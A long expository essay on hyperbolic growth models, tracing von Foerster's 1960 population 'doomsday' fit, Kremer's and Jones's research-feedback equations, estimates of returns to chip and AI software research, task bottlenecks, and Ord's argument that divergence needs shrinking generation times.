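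The economist Charles Jones raised a harder objection, which Kremer discusses. If technology's growth rate were proportional to population, it should have risen sharply after the Second World War, but it stayed level or fell. Jones thought it more plausible that a given number of people produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. Kremer showed that this would have changed the historical curve little. Even if each invention added a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, population's growth rate would still have risen roughly as the two-thirds power of population. That makes p about 1.67, so the curve diverges.

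### Which link broke

Kremer's steps assume that population adjusts at once to whatever the land can support, but real populations take time to grow. This delay made little difference while technology improved slowly, because population caught up with each improvement and people stayed poor. Once technology was improving faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then fell, and better technology no longer produced a larger generation of inventors.

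Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In Kremer's model, the feedback itself causes this transition, because the acceleration makes people rich enough to have small families.

Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children, not because of hunger or overcrowding. The world had more food per person in 2000 than in 1960. In an S-curve, growth slows because it is approaching a ceiling, but this slowdown shows that a diverging trend can also slow before it hits a physical limit.

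Physical limits would soon have stopped population from following the hyperbola. By 2002 the formula required population to grow at 4% a year, about the rate of the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, such as Kenya around 1980. For the whole world to grow much faster, women would have had to have more children than they ever have. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, who attributes most of the acceleration in recent centuries to falling mortality, especially among children, and says that once few children died, further declines could add little to growth.

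Ediev adds that people turned out to have the "peoplo-stat" built in. Surveys almost everywhere find that people want about two children, close to the family size von Foerster's team recommended. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The team had asked for that reduction too, but expected that governments would need taxes or laws to achieve it.

### Fitting the curve again

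Johansen and Sornette refitted the hyperbola in 2001, using United Nations figures up to 1998. The data barely constrained the date of infinite population. Curves that diverged in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all matched the acceleration, and a simple version of the equation with the date left free gave 2078. To narrow the range, they added oscillations around the main curve that speed up as the date approaches, and got 2052, give or take ten years. World output and several stock market indices were consistent with the same date.

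Like Nagy and colleagues later, they read a singularity as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite population, and they thought this change had already started. The growth rate had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the fitted date, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They were right that growth was changing. But if the change can begin 80 years before the date, nothing in particular has to happen in 2052, and the date can't be tested. Their date is also 25 years later than the one published in 1960. A population that has begun to fall behind a hyperbola tends to make the fitted date later, so the later date could simply be a symptom of the hyperbola's failure.

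In 2020 David Roodman, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of dA/dt = kA^p to world output since 10,000 BCE. Output seems better to fit than population, because it can rise without anyone having more children. His version includes random shocks, so a plague or a lucky century counts as part of the process rather than as an error in the model, and it gives a range of possible futures instead of one curve. The best fit had p at about 1.55, and nearly every simulated future diverged, with a median date of 2047. But since about 1970 the world economy has grown more slowly than the fitted model predicts, so output started to fall behind at about the same time as population. Roodman took the result mainly as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy, and didn't treat 2047 as a forecast.

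Both of these fits look for one law covering the whole record. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found at least three different regimes. From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially and took some 1,900 years to double. It then began to accelerate, following the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

where T and C are constants. This is the equation for an S-curve with the minus sign changed to a plus. It is also the equation behind Moravec's mixed case, so growth is nearly exponential while N is small and hyperbolic once N is large.

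With the constants that fit the data up to 1700, the curve diverges in 3130. Around 1693 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and with new constants the date moved to 2030. The physicist Victor Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

This undermines the claim about Charlemagne. A ruler in 800, or even in 1700, with Yakovenko's data and the right equation, would have been wrong by eleven centuries. The sharp hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2026 or 2030 describes only about 300 years, from 1700 to 2000, and other evidence that it runs through all of history depends on fitting one curve to data that follow two. Paul Christiano disagrees, at least about output. He sees no break in the growth of the world economy at the Industrial Revolution, only a change in whether growth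 produced more people or richer ones. Both views could be right, since output and population can behave differently, but the early output figures are too weak to show it.

Yakovenko also predicted what comes next by replacing the divergence with a smooth peak, which gave a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. He argues that the slowdown has to start near the present because the hyperbola's characteristic growth time was approaching the length of a human life, and a population can't renew itself faster than that. This is a good reason to expect the hyperbola to end, but not much help in predicting what should replace it. His curve has population growing at about 0.4% a year in 2026, roughly half the real rate. The 2030 date also depends partly on his method. He notes that curves diverging in 2040 or 2050 fit the data before 2000 well enough, but can't fit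 the later data with the kind of smoothing he chose. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

### How good are the early figures?

Nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, let alone in 10,000 BCE, and most long series go back to the same few sources, above all a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used it, and so did Angus Maddison, whose estimates of historical output are the standard reference. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison used the atlas to fill gaps in his data and relied heavily on it for everything before 1500. So two studies that use different series may agree only because both series draw on the atlas.

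The output figures are even less independent. According to Hanson (2000), the economist Brad De Long estimated early world output using a straight-line relation between population growth and income per person. The relation held from roughly 1850 to 1950, and De Long used it to work out earlier incomes from population growth. Johansen and Sornette used his series, so when they found that output and population pointed to the same date, they were to some extent comparing population with itself. De Long notes in his paper that a match between his population figures and those of other authorities doesn't mean the estimates are correct.

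It is hard to doubt that population grew faster than exponentially over the period as a whole. If it had always grown at the 2% a year of the 1960s, a single couple would have reached three billion in about eleven centuries, so growth must have been far slower for most of history. But errors in the early figures could easily change the apparent shape of the rise, including whether there was a break around 1700 or an exponential phase before 3000 BCE. The slowdown is the best-established part of this history, because it happened after 1950, when most countries were taking censuses.

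### What demographers say now

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall of the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the 1960 paper in *Science*, which had first published it. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises his essay. Birchenall credits von Foerster for the mathematics and notes that the hyperbola did better in the 1960s and 1970s than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth. The error was to treat the demographic conditions of one period as permanent. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic period, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

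Birchenall argues that extending a low birth rate for a thousand years is no safer than extending a high one. Deaths exceed births in Japan by enough to shrink its population by 0.77% a year, and he jokes that if the whole world did the same, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A steady decline at that rate would actually leave about two million people alive by then, so his calculation must include something more.) He also writes that present rates of progress in AI may be real and important without putting the world on an inevitable path to endlessly accelerating growth.

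Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist who has written a book on how many people the Earth can support, is more concerned with timing. He told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The population growth rate peaked within a few years of von Foerster's 1960 paper, though nobody knew it at the time.

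Cohen's remark is a problem for anyone who wants to use a fitted curve as a warning. The 1960 curve fitted about as well as such a curve can, with a margin of error of only a few years, but population growth departed from it almost at once. The 24 estimates could not have revealed this in advance, because the cause was a change in how many children people wanted. Data on family size in the richer countries might have revealed it, since birth rates in France and Britain had fallen long before 1960.

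Ediev doesn't think the fit was just an accident, however. He thinks it may have reflected a real feedback, in which larger populations produced more knowledge and knowledge kept more people alive. That feedback lasted for centuries and then stopped.

The writer Scott Alexander has argued that AI could restart hyperbolic growth, in an essay that he labels very speculative and credits largely to conversations with Christiano. For most of history, he says, extra wealth led to more people, some of whom had ideas. Since the demographic transition, extra wealth has gone into machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but doesn't invent anything, so growth stopped accelerating. If AI systems could do research, extra wealth would again produce more researchers, without the twenty-year wait for children to grow up or the limit set by how many children parents want. Growth could then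 be hyperbolic again until it met some other obstacle.

Alexander is right that Kremer's loop broke where ideas stopped leading to more people, and AI researchers would be a substitute for the missing people. But Jones's objection applies to the other link, from people to ideas. World population has more than doubled since 1960 and the number of professional researchers has risen much faster, yet technology has not improved at a faster percentage rate. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a growing supply of researchers, human or artificial, might produce only steady growth.

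## Can research feedback outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas?

Growth can still diverge while ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough. Charles Jones, who raised the objection to Kremer, published an equation in 1995 that makes the comparison possible, and most economists who study AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 1/2. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.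 If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

With β above 0, a fixed staff produces growth slower than exponential, so steady growth needs a growing staff. Suppose the number of researchers rises by n% a year. The growth rate of the technology then settles where the extra researchers exactly make up for the harder ideas, at

growth rate = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times the technology doubles each time the research put into it doubles. If the technology grows more than r times as fast as the research staff, ideas get harder to find more quickly than the added staff can offset, and growth slows. If it grows less than r times as fast, growth speeds up.

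This helps explain why steady growth is so common even though the equation dA/dt = kA^p produces it only if p is exactly 1. In Jones's account, technology grows exponentially because the number of researchers does, and β doesn't need any special value.

### When the technology supplies the researchers

The number of human researchers depends on births, schooling and budgets, which don't closely follow the state of any one technology. If the researchers are programs, better technology directly increases their number. Let C be a fixed stock of computing and A the amount of research that each unit of it can do. The number of researchers is then L = CA. Ord puts this into Jones's equation and gets

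dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth diverges when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1.

Each time the technology doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, and each doubling of research produces r more doublings of the technology. If r is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, so doubling times shrink. If r is below 1, it leads to less than one, so growth slows.

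The halving series of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky is the special case where β = 0. Growth can also diverge when β is above 0, as long as the difficulty of ideas rises more slowly than the number of researchers grows.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared this kind of threshold to the one in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A reaction could sustain itself only if each neutron led, on average, to more than one new neutron. Enrico Fermi understood the atoms well enough to calculate that this would happen between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Someone who only extrapolated the neutron counts would have had no warning. Nobody understands research as well as Fermi understood uranium, so economists have to estimate r from historical records, which is closer to extrapolating the neutron counts.

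### What the chip record implies

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. For chips, they divided the combined research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wage of high-skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year, so each effective researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

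The 18-fold rise, which people often cite to explain why Moore's law had to slow, is only about 4.2 doublings. The transistor count doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r is about 5. With λ set to 1, β is 0.2, the lowest value in the study apart from one of the two cotton measures, which was negative.

Output per researcher fell steeply in chips, the fastest-growing industry. Bloom and colleagues explain that this happened because research effort grew so quickly, probably in response to fast-rising demand for better chips. Ideas about chips got harder to find fairly slowly relative to how much chips improved. Even so, with β at 0.2, the transistor count would have risen only about a thousandfold by 2014 if the research staff had stayed at its 1971 size, instead of about three-million-fold.

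If chips did the research, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, p would be 1.8. Starting from 35% a year, growth would diverge in 3.6 years, with each doubling taking 57% as long as the one before. These values meet the condition for divergence even though they also imply that ideas are getting harder to find. Human research effort grew by about 7% a year, whereas effort that kept pace with the chips would have grown by 35%.

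The value of r depends on which research is counted. A narrow measure, which weights each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, rose 8-fold and gives an r of 7.3. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold rise and an r of 2.6, though Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. For r to fall to 1, research effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold, as much as the transistor count did.

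The date of divergence depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio, r. Bloom and colleagues also tried a λ of 3/4, for which their figures give a β of about 0.15. That leaves r at 5 but lowers p to 1.6 and lengthens the time to divergence from 3.6 years to 4.8.

A more serious problem is that programs need computing performance, which grew more slowly than transistor counts. If research effort kept growing at its long-run average of 6.8% a year, the 8% annual growth that Thompson found in performance per dollar up to 2013 gives an r of only about 1.1, and the 4% he found for processor performance up to 2018 gives about 0.6. Graphics chips, which run most AI programs, did better. Even so, an r of 5 is the return on fitting more transistors onto a chip, and the return on computing performance is probably lower.

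### Returns to software research

Better chips also have to be manufactured before anyone can use them, whereas a better program can run on existing computers. Yudkowsky's scenario for a sudden takeoff relies on this, and recent work on r has mostly studied software. In that work, A is software efficiency, which doubles when a program can do the same task with half the computation.

The usual method compares how fast efficiency improved with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measured research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022. He estimated that the computing needed for a given result fell about 2.5-fold a year, so his r, the ratio of the two growth rates, is slightly above 1. He also collected earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden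 (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024).

| What improved | Central r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 2.6–7.3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 0.3 | none | Bloom and colleagues |
| Language models, efficiency | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
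| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI models, mostly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

The range for chips comes from different ways of counting research, while most of the software ranges come from uncertainty in the data. Four of the five central estimates for software are above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The software data therefore point towards divergence but do not establish it.

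Modellers can also take different numbers from the same study. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy that automates its work with AI, uses an r of about 1.25 for software, taken from the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho across several fields. At that value, research feedback outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas, but the study's figure for chess alone, 0.83, would imply the opposite. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the study as the most detailed so far and calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth in software inconclusive.

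To estimate how quickly progress could accelerate with r above 1, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates across three kinds of AI research. They got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes that AI systems already do all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

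However, a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated each other's work and also helped one another a great deal. Kremer once considered a λ above 1 for whole societies, but most economists assume it is at most 1. If r stays at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 44 months with a λ of 1/2. Growth still diverges in both cases, but the nearly two more years at the lower λ might matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare.

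Another weakness of simple growth ratios is that they attribute all progress to researchers, though AI companies also ran ever larger experiments over the same years. If researchers produced only half the gains, their r is half as large, and every central estimate for software in the table falls below 1. Nobody outside the companies knows the right share. Partly to settle this, Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

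All the estimates also come from research by humans, whose brains didn't improve along with their tools. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems could therefore get higher returns than these estimates. But some past gains may have been easy and unrepeatable, such as deleting duplicate text from language models' training data, in which case r will be lower in future.

### Tasks that machines can't do

Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could, then adding more AI researchers won't help with a task that none of them can do.

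Suppose AI systems can do 90% of research tasks, only humans can do the other 10%, and every task is essential. The human researchers all move to the remaining tasks, so ten times as many people work on those tasks as before. Research speeds up tenfold, but adding more AI researchers can't speed it up further.

If some extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another, the ceiling is higher. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0 when tasks must be done in fixed proportions and rises as they become easier to swap. For any σ below 1, the most research that a fixed human staff can reach, as a multiple of what it does alone, is

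ceiling = (share of tasks left to humans)^(−1/(1−σ))

If humans still do a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0, 100 when σ is 0.5, and about 370 when σ is 0.61, the default in *GATE*. Once research effort reaches the ceiling, improving the AI systems further adds no more effort, and rising difficulty slows growth again.

So if σ is below 1, a fixed share of human tasks, however small, prevents divergence, but not necessarily a very large acceleration. Suppose research in the chip example rises in step with the chips until it hits a ceiling of 100, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2. For about three and a half years, growth looks like divergence. By then the chips are 100 times better and double every 18 days. After that, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, but growth doesn't fall back to 35% a year until the chips are ten billion times better than at the start. Reaching that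 point takes about 17 years in total, compared with 66 years at a steady 35%. Physical limits would almost certainly stop the chips long before then, so the bottleneck might never be what ends the boom.

Growth can keep diverging if the share of human tasks keeps shrinking. Tadepalli derived the speed this requires and got two conditions, both of which must hold:

- The efficiency condition is the ordinary r above 1. Without it, the same computing can't run enough additional researchers.
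- The capability condition is that AI systems take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling.

To estimate the capability condition, he used METR's time horizons, adjusted for the share of their growth that came from software. He assumed that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. He then calculated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans. This condition also requires a return above 1, and his estimate was 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

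Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, which drew each input at random from its plausible range. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter condition in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. So by his estimates, the returns to software research are a bigger obstacle than the tasks that resist automation.

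This result depends heavily on the assumption about length. A task can be short and still resist automation, for instance because it needs access to a laboratory or the judgement to choose a research direction. Tadepalli's equation for capability also lets the human share keep shrinking towards zero, so it can't represent a task that is never automated.

### Experiments and factories

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments, which may be the most important scarce input in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether more researchers can make up for less experimental computing. Their answer depended on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, researchers and computing are needed in nearly fixed proportions, and a software explosion isn't possible.

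Chan and colleagues consider the matter open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers have already found regularities that let them extrapolate from very small models, and AI systems might find better ones. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium slowed by a control rod, would look for a way around the obstacle. But human researchers do this too, and their past successes are already part of the measured values of r. The reply therefore supports a higher r only if AI systems would be better at it than people have been.

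The same question arises for chips, because research spending pays for clean rooms, test wafers and machines as well as engineers. Suppose thinking accounts for a share *a* of research and can partly replace the other inputs, with σ at exactly 1. If the other inputs stay fixed, divergence requires *a* × r > 1. With an r of 5, as for chips, thinking has to account for more than a fifth of research. With an r of 1.2, as for software, it has to account for more than five-sixths. Chip progress could therefore diverge with a much heavier dependence on fixed equipment than software progress could. If σ is below 1, fixed equipment eventually stops the divergence in both cases.

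Research may also become harder to divide among more people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the standard models for assuming that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. That may be a fair approximation when a field grows from a thousand researchers to two thousand, but millions of AI researchers are far outside the historical record. If the objection is right, λ in Jones's equation falls as L grows, and growth would stop accelerating once λ dropped below β. For chips, where β is 0.2, this happens only when doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by less than 15%. For software, even a modest fall in λ might be enough. The essay still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

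### Two kinds of economic singularity

Bottlenecks also determine what would happen to the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguished two outcomes that people call a singularity. In Type I, growth accelerates without limit but never diverges, as in a double exponential, while in Type II it diverges.

Machines that do all the work of production can cause a Type I singularity. Output then depends on the stock of machines multiplied by the level of technology, and the economy reinvests part of its output in more machines. If human researchers raise technology by 2% a year, the growth rate of the machine stock also rises by 2% a year, so growth accelerates forever but its rate takes 35 years to double. A Type II singularity needs stronger feedback, for example from machines that also do the research, with returns high enough to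 overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Both outcomes can fail if some essential tasks are hard to improve. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. As farms became more productive, food became cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy, so further gains in farming now add little to total growth. Similarly, if machines become extremely good at most tasks, growth may come to depend on the few tasks where progress is slow. Benjamin Jones, one of the economists who defined the two types, applies this idea to research in Jones (2025). How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

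The returns to research look much lower for the whole economy than for chips or software. In the published version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the United States, which makes r about 0.32. With r that low, feedback from research results alone would not produce divergence. But an economy with automated workers has another feedback, because it can use its output to build more workers. If doubling all the machines, buildings and automated workers multiplies output by 2^d, and the economy also pays for research out of its output, growth accelerates when d + r is above 1.

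*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, uses this reasoning to show that the difficulty of research prevents explosive growth only if d is 0.68 or less. Fixed resources such as land hold d below 1, but they earn a small share of income in modern economies, so d is probably above 0.68 today. It could be lower in an economy short of energy or minerals, and according to the review, present figures may not carry over. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their survey of the economics of advanced AI that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

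In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked for signs of this in economic data and asked how easily computing can substitute for ordinary inputs. If it substitutes easily, an economy approaching a singularity should show faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and productivity growth had, if anything, slowed. The capital share had risen, but so slowly that extrapolating the trend put a singularity about a century away.

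These results are good evidence that the economy as a whole was not accelerating when Nordhaus collected his data, but weaker evidence about the effects of automated research, because the data end before AI systems could do much research. If the economy behaved like Moravec's mixed case, Nordhaus's tests might detect a singularity only shortly before it arrived, especially if the acceleration began inside a few AI companies whose research is a tiny part of the economy.

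### Feedback loops that reinforce each other

Most estimates of r consider one technology at a time, but better software and better chips both increase how much research AI systems can do. If machines do all the research in both fields, doubling research effort produces r doublings in software and a separate r doublings in chips, and the effects multiply. Progress then diverges when the two values of r add up to more than 1. For example, software with an r of 0.7 and chips with an r of 0.5 would each slow down alone but diverge together.

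Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out the general condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields, including an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to AI trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

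In a rough calculation with σ at 1, automating 5% of chip research adds 5% of the r for chips. If that r is 5, the addition is 0.25, which would raise software's r from 0.9 to 1.15 and turn a slowdown into divergence. If it is 1.2, the addition is only 0.06. The effect of partial automation therefore depends on the estimate of r for chips, which falls sharply when progress is measured in computing rather than transistors. With σ below 1, the tasks that people still did would eventually hold chip research back, but Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change their result as long as automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence, because nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

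Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates that the feedback loop in software has a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, the one in chip technology 65%, and the one in chip production 80%. Chip production has the best odds partly because it relies least on new ideas. If AI systems and robots could build every part of a chip plant, twice as many chips would support twice as many workers, who could build chips twice as fast. Chip production would grow exponentially at a steady rate even without new ideas, and any improvement in the technology would make that growth accelerate.

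AI researchers in a survey reported in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* were more cautious, with the median respondent giving a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching human abilities. Their question included a deadline and Forethought's did not, so the two sets of odds may differ less than they appear to. Agreement among the more favourable estimates is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be, because Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, is an author of three of the studies of research feedback described here and of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

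## Can growth diverge when every round of improvement takes time?

In most of the models behind r, an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. In a paper published in August 2026, he argues that growth can diverge only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and that the size of each improvement matters much less.

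### The general condition for divergence

Ord starts by letting the speed of progress depend on the current level in any way at all, not only as kA^p:

dA/dt = f(A)

The only restriction is that f(A) stays above zero, since otherwise growth would stop. At a speed of f(A), a small rise dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these small times over the whole climb gives

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

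If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at T. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Starting from A = 1, f(A) = A² gives an integral of exactly 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, the integral is the logarithm of A, which grows without bound, so A never becomes infinite in finite time.

Superexponential growth requires less than divergence does, because the growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to rise past every fixed level. The function A log(A) meets this requirement but not the blow-up condition, and it produces the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. Multiplying it by log(log(A)) gives a triple exponential, one more logarithm gives a quadruple exponential, and so on. None of these curves reaches infinity in finite time, but raising the last factor in any of the functions to a power even slightly above 1 makes growth diverge.

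These functions fill a narrow band between exponential growth and divergence, and the power laws that economists use jump straight over it.

The table shows how long four curves take to reach a given level if each starts at A = 10 with a growth rate of 35% a year.

| Speed of progress is proportional to | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1 million | Reaches 10^100 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
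| A | 13.2 years | 32.9 years | 651 years | Never |
| A log(A) | 7.2 years | 11.8 years | 30.3 years | Never |
| A^1.1 | 10.5 years | 19.5 years | 28.6 years | 28.6 years |
| A log(A)² | 4.4 years | 5.5 years | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |

The double exponential, A log(A), reaches a million almost eight years before A^1.1 does, although only A^1.1 diverges. A^1.1 doesn't catch up until both are at about 10^77, a few orders of magnitude below the number of atoms in the observable universe. For any real technology, the double exponential would therefore be ahead throughout.

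Ord concedes that growth is unlikely to fall in this band by chance, and he would consider the band a minor detail if progress were continuous.

### Growth in rounds

Feedback loops usually work in steps. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe the feedback well enough, but in AI research a step can last months.

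Suppose that A rises only at the end of each round, by an amount f(A). If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and reaches about 10 trillion after the sixth round. This growth is roughly double exponential, but A stays finite after any number of rounds. The continuous equation with the same f(A) reaches infinity at the end of the first round, when A in the stepwise version is 2.

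*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* compares continuous and stepwise versions of its models of population and innovation, and again only the continuous ones diverge. The paper concludes that singularities come from the continuous approximation, so a fitted date for one says little about when growth will slow. The warning about dates is sound, but stepwise growth can still diverge. The paper's stepwise models stay finite because all their steps last equally long.

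Ord lets the rounds vary in length. He proves that A diverges if, and only if, the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the durations have no finite total. Then only a finite number of rounds can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date.
2. Suppose the gains do have a finite total. Then A can never rise above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds take place.
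3. Suppose the durations have a finite total, S, and the gains have no limit. Pick any level, however high. Some round takes A past it, and that round ends before S, because infinitely many rounds still have to follow it. So A passes every level before S, which means that it diverges.

Step 1 implies that a minimum round time rules out divergence. If every round takes at least a month, at most 120 rounds fit into a decade, so A is still finite at the end, however much each round adds.

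Larger gains per round can't make A diverge in finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2,048 after three rounds, and after the fourth, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the durations add up without limit, so A is still finite at any given time. In his other example, the *n*th round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. If the first round lasts a year, the durations add up to about 100.6 years, at which point A diverges.

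The second loop is hardly an explosion, though. A year before it diverges, A has risen by only about 461, and each round already lasts just 10^−202 years, far less than any physical process could take. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on how curves behave at infinity, but hopes it will still be useful for real processes, which stop earlier. His two examples are a reason to be careful about this, because the loop that doesn't diverge would change the world in two years, while the one that does would barely grow in a century.

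Ord also separates generation time from doubling time, which people often use to recognise divergence. Suppose every round lasts three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. These are 1, 2, 4 and 8 doublings, so the average doubling time falls from three months to about eleven days within a year and keeps halving. The doubling time also keeps halving in Yudkowsky's argument, but there it halves with every doubling, whereas here it halves once per round, and each round contains twice as many doublings as the last. Each round still takes three months, so A never becomes infinite.

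### Can the rounds keep getting shorter?

The feedback loops Ord considers differ widely in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model, such as its instructions and tools, can take seconds.

Ord expects loops that take seconds to run out of improvements quickly, even though their speed makes them look promising for divergence. An AI system that keeps redesigning the software around an unchanged model will probably find some gains and then stop improving. Further gains would require a better model, which would again take months.

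Chan and colleagues are less pessimistic about software, because a company can put an improved system back into research almost immediately. Training runs can currently last three months or more, but companies can repeatedly improve an existing model after its main training. More efficient training would also let a system reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps like these runs hold back progress, and that it is unclear how far the workarounds can go.

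More efficient training could in principle satisfy Ord's condition. If the first run takes 13 weeks and each round halves the training time of the next, the runs take 26 weeks in total, and progress diverges after half a year. If each round also needs a week of testing, which doesn't shrink, the rounds settle towards a week each, about 26 fit into the first year, and progress doesn't diverge. Even so, if each round doubled the system's ability, that ability would be about 67 million times higher at the end of the year. A company could also use more efficient training to run larger projects of the same length instead of shorter ones, and competition would give it a reason to.

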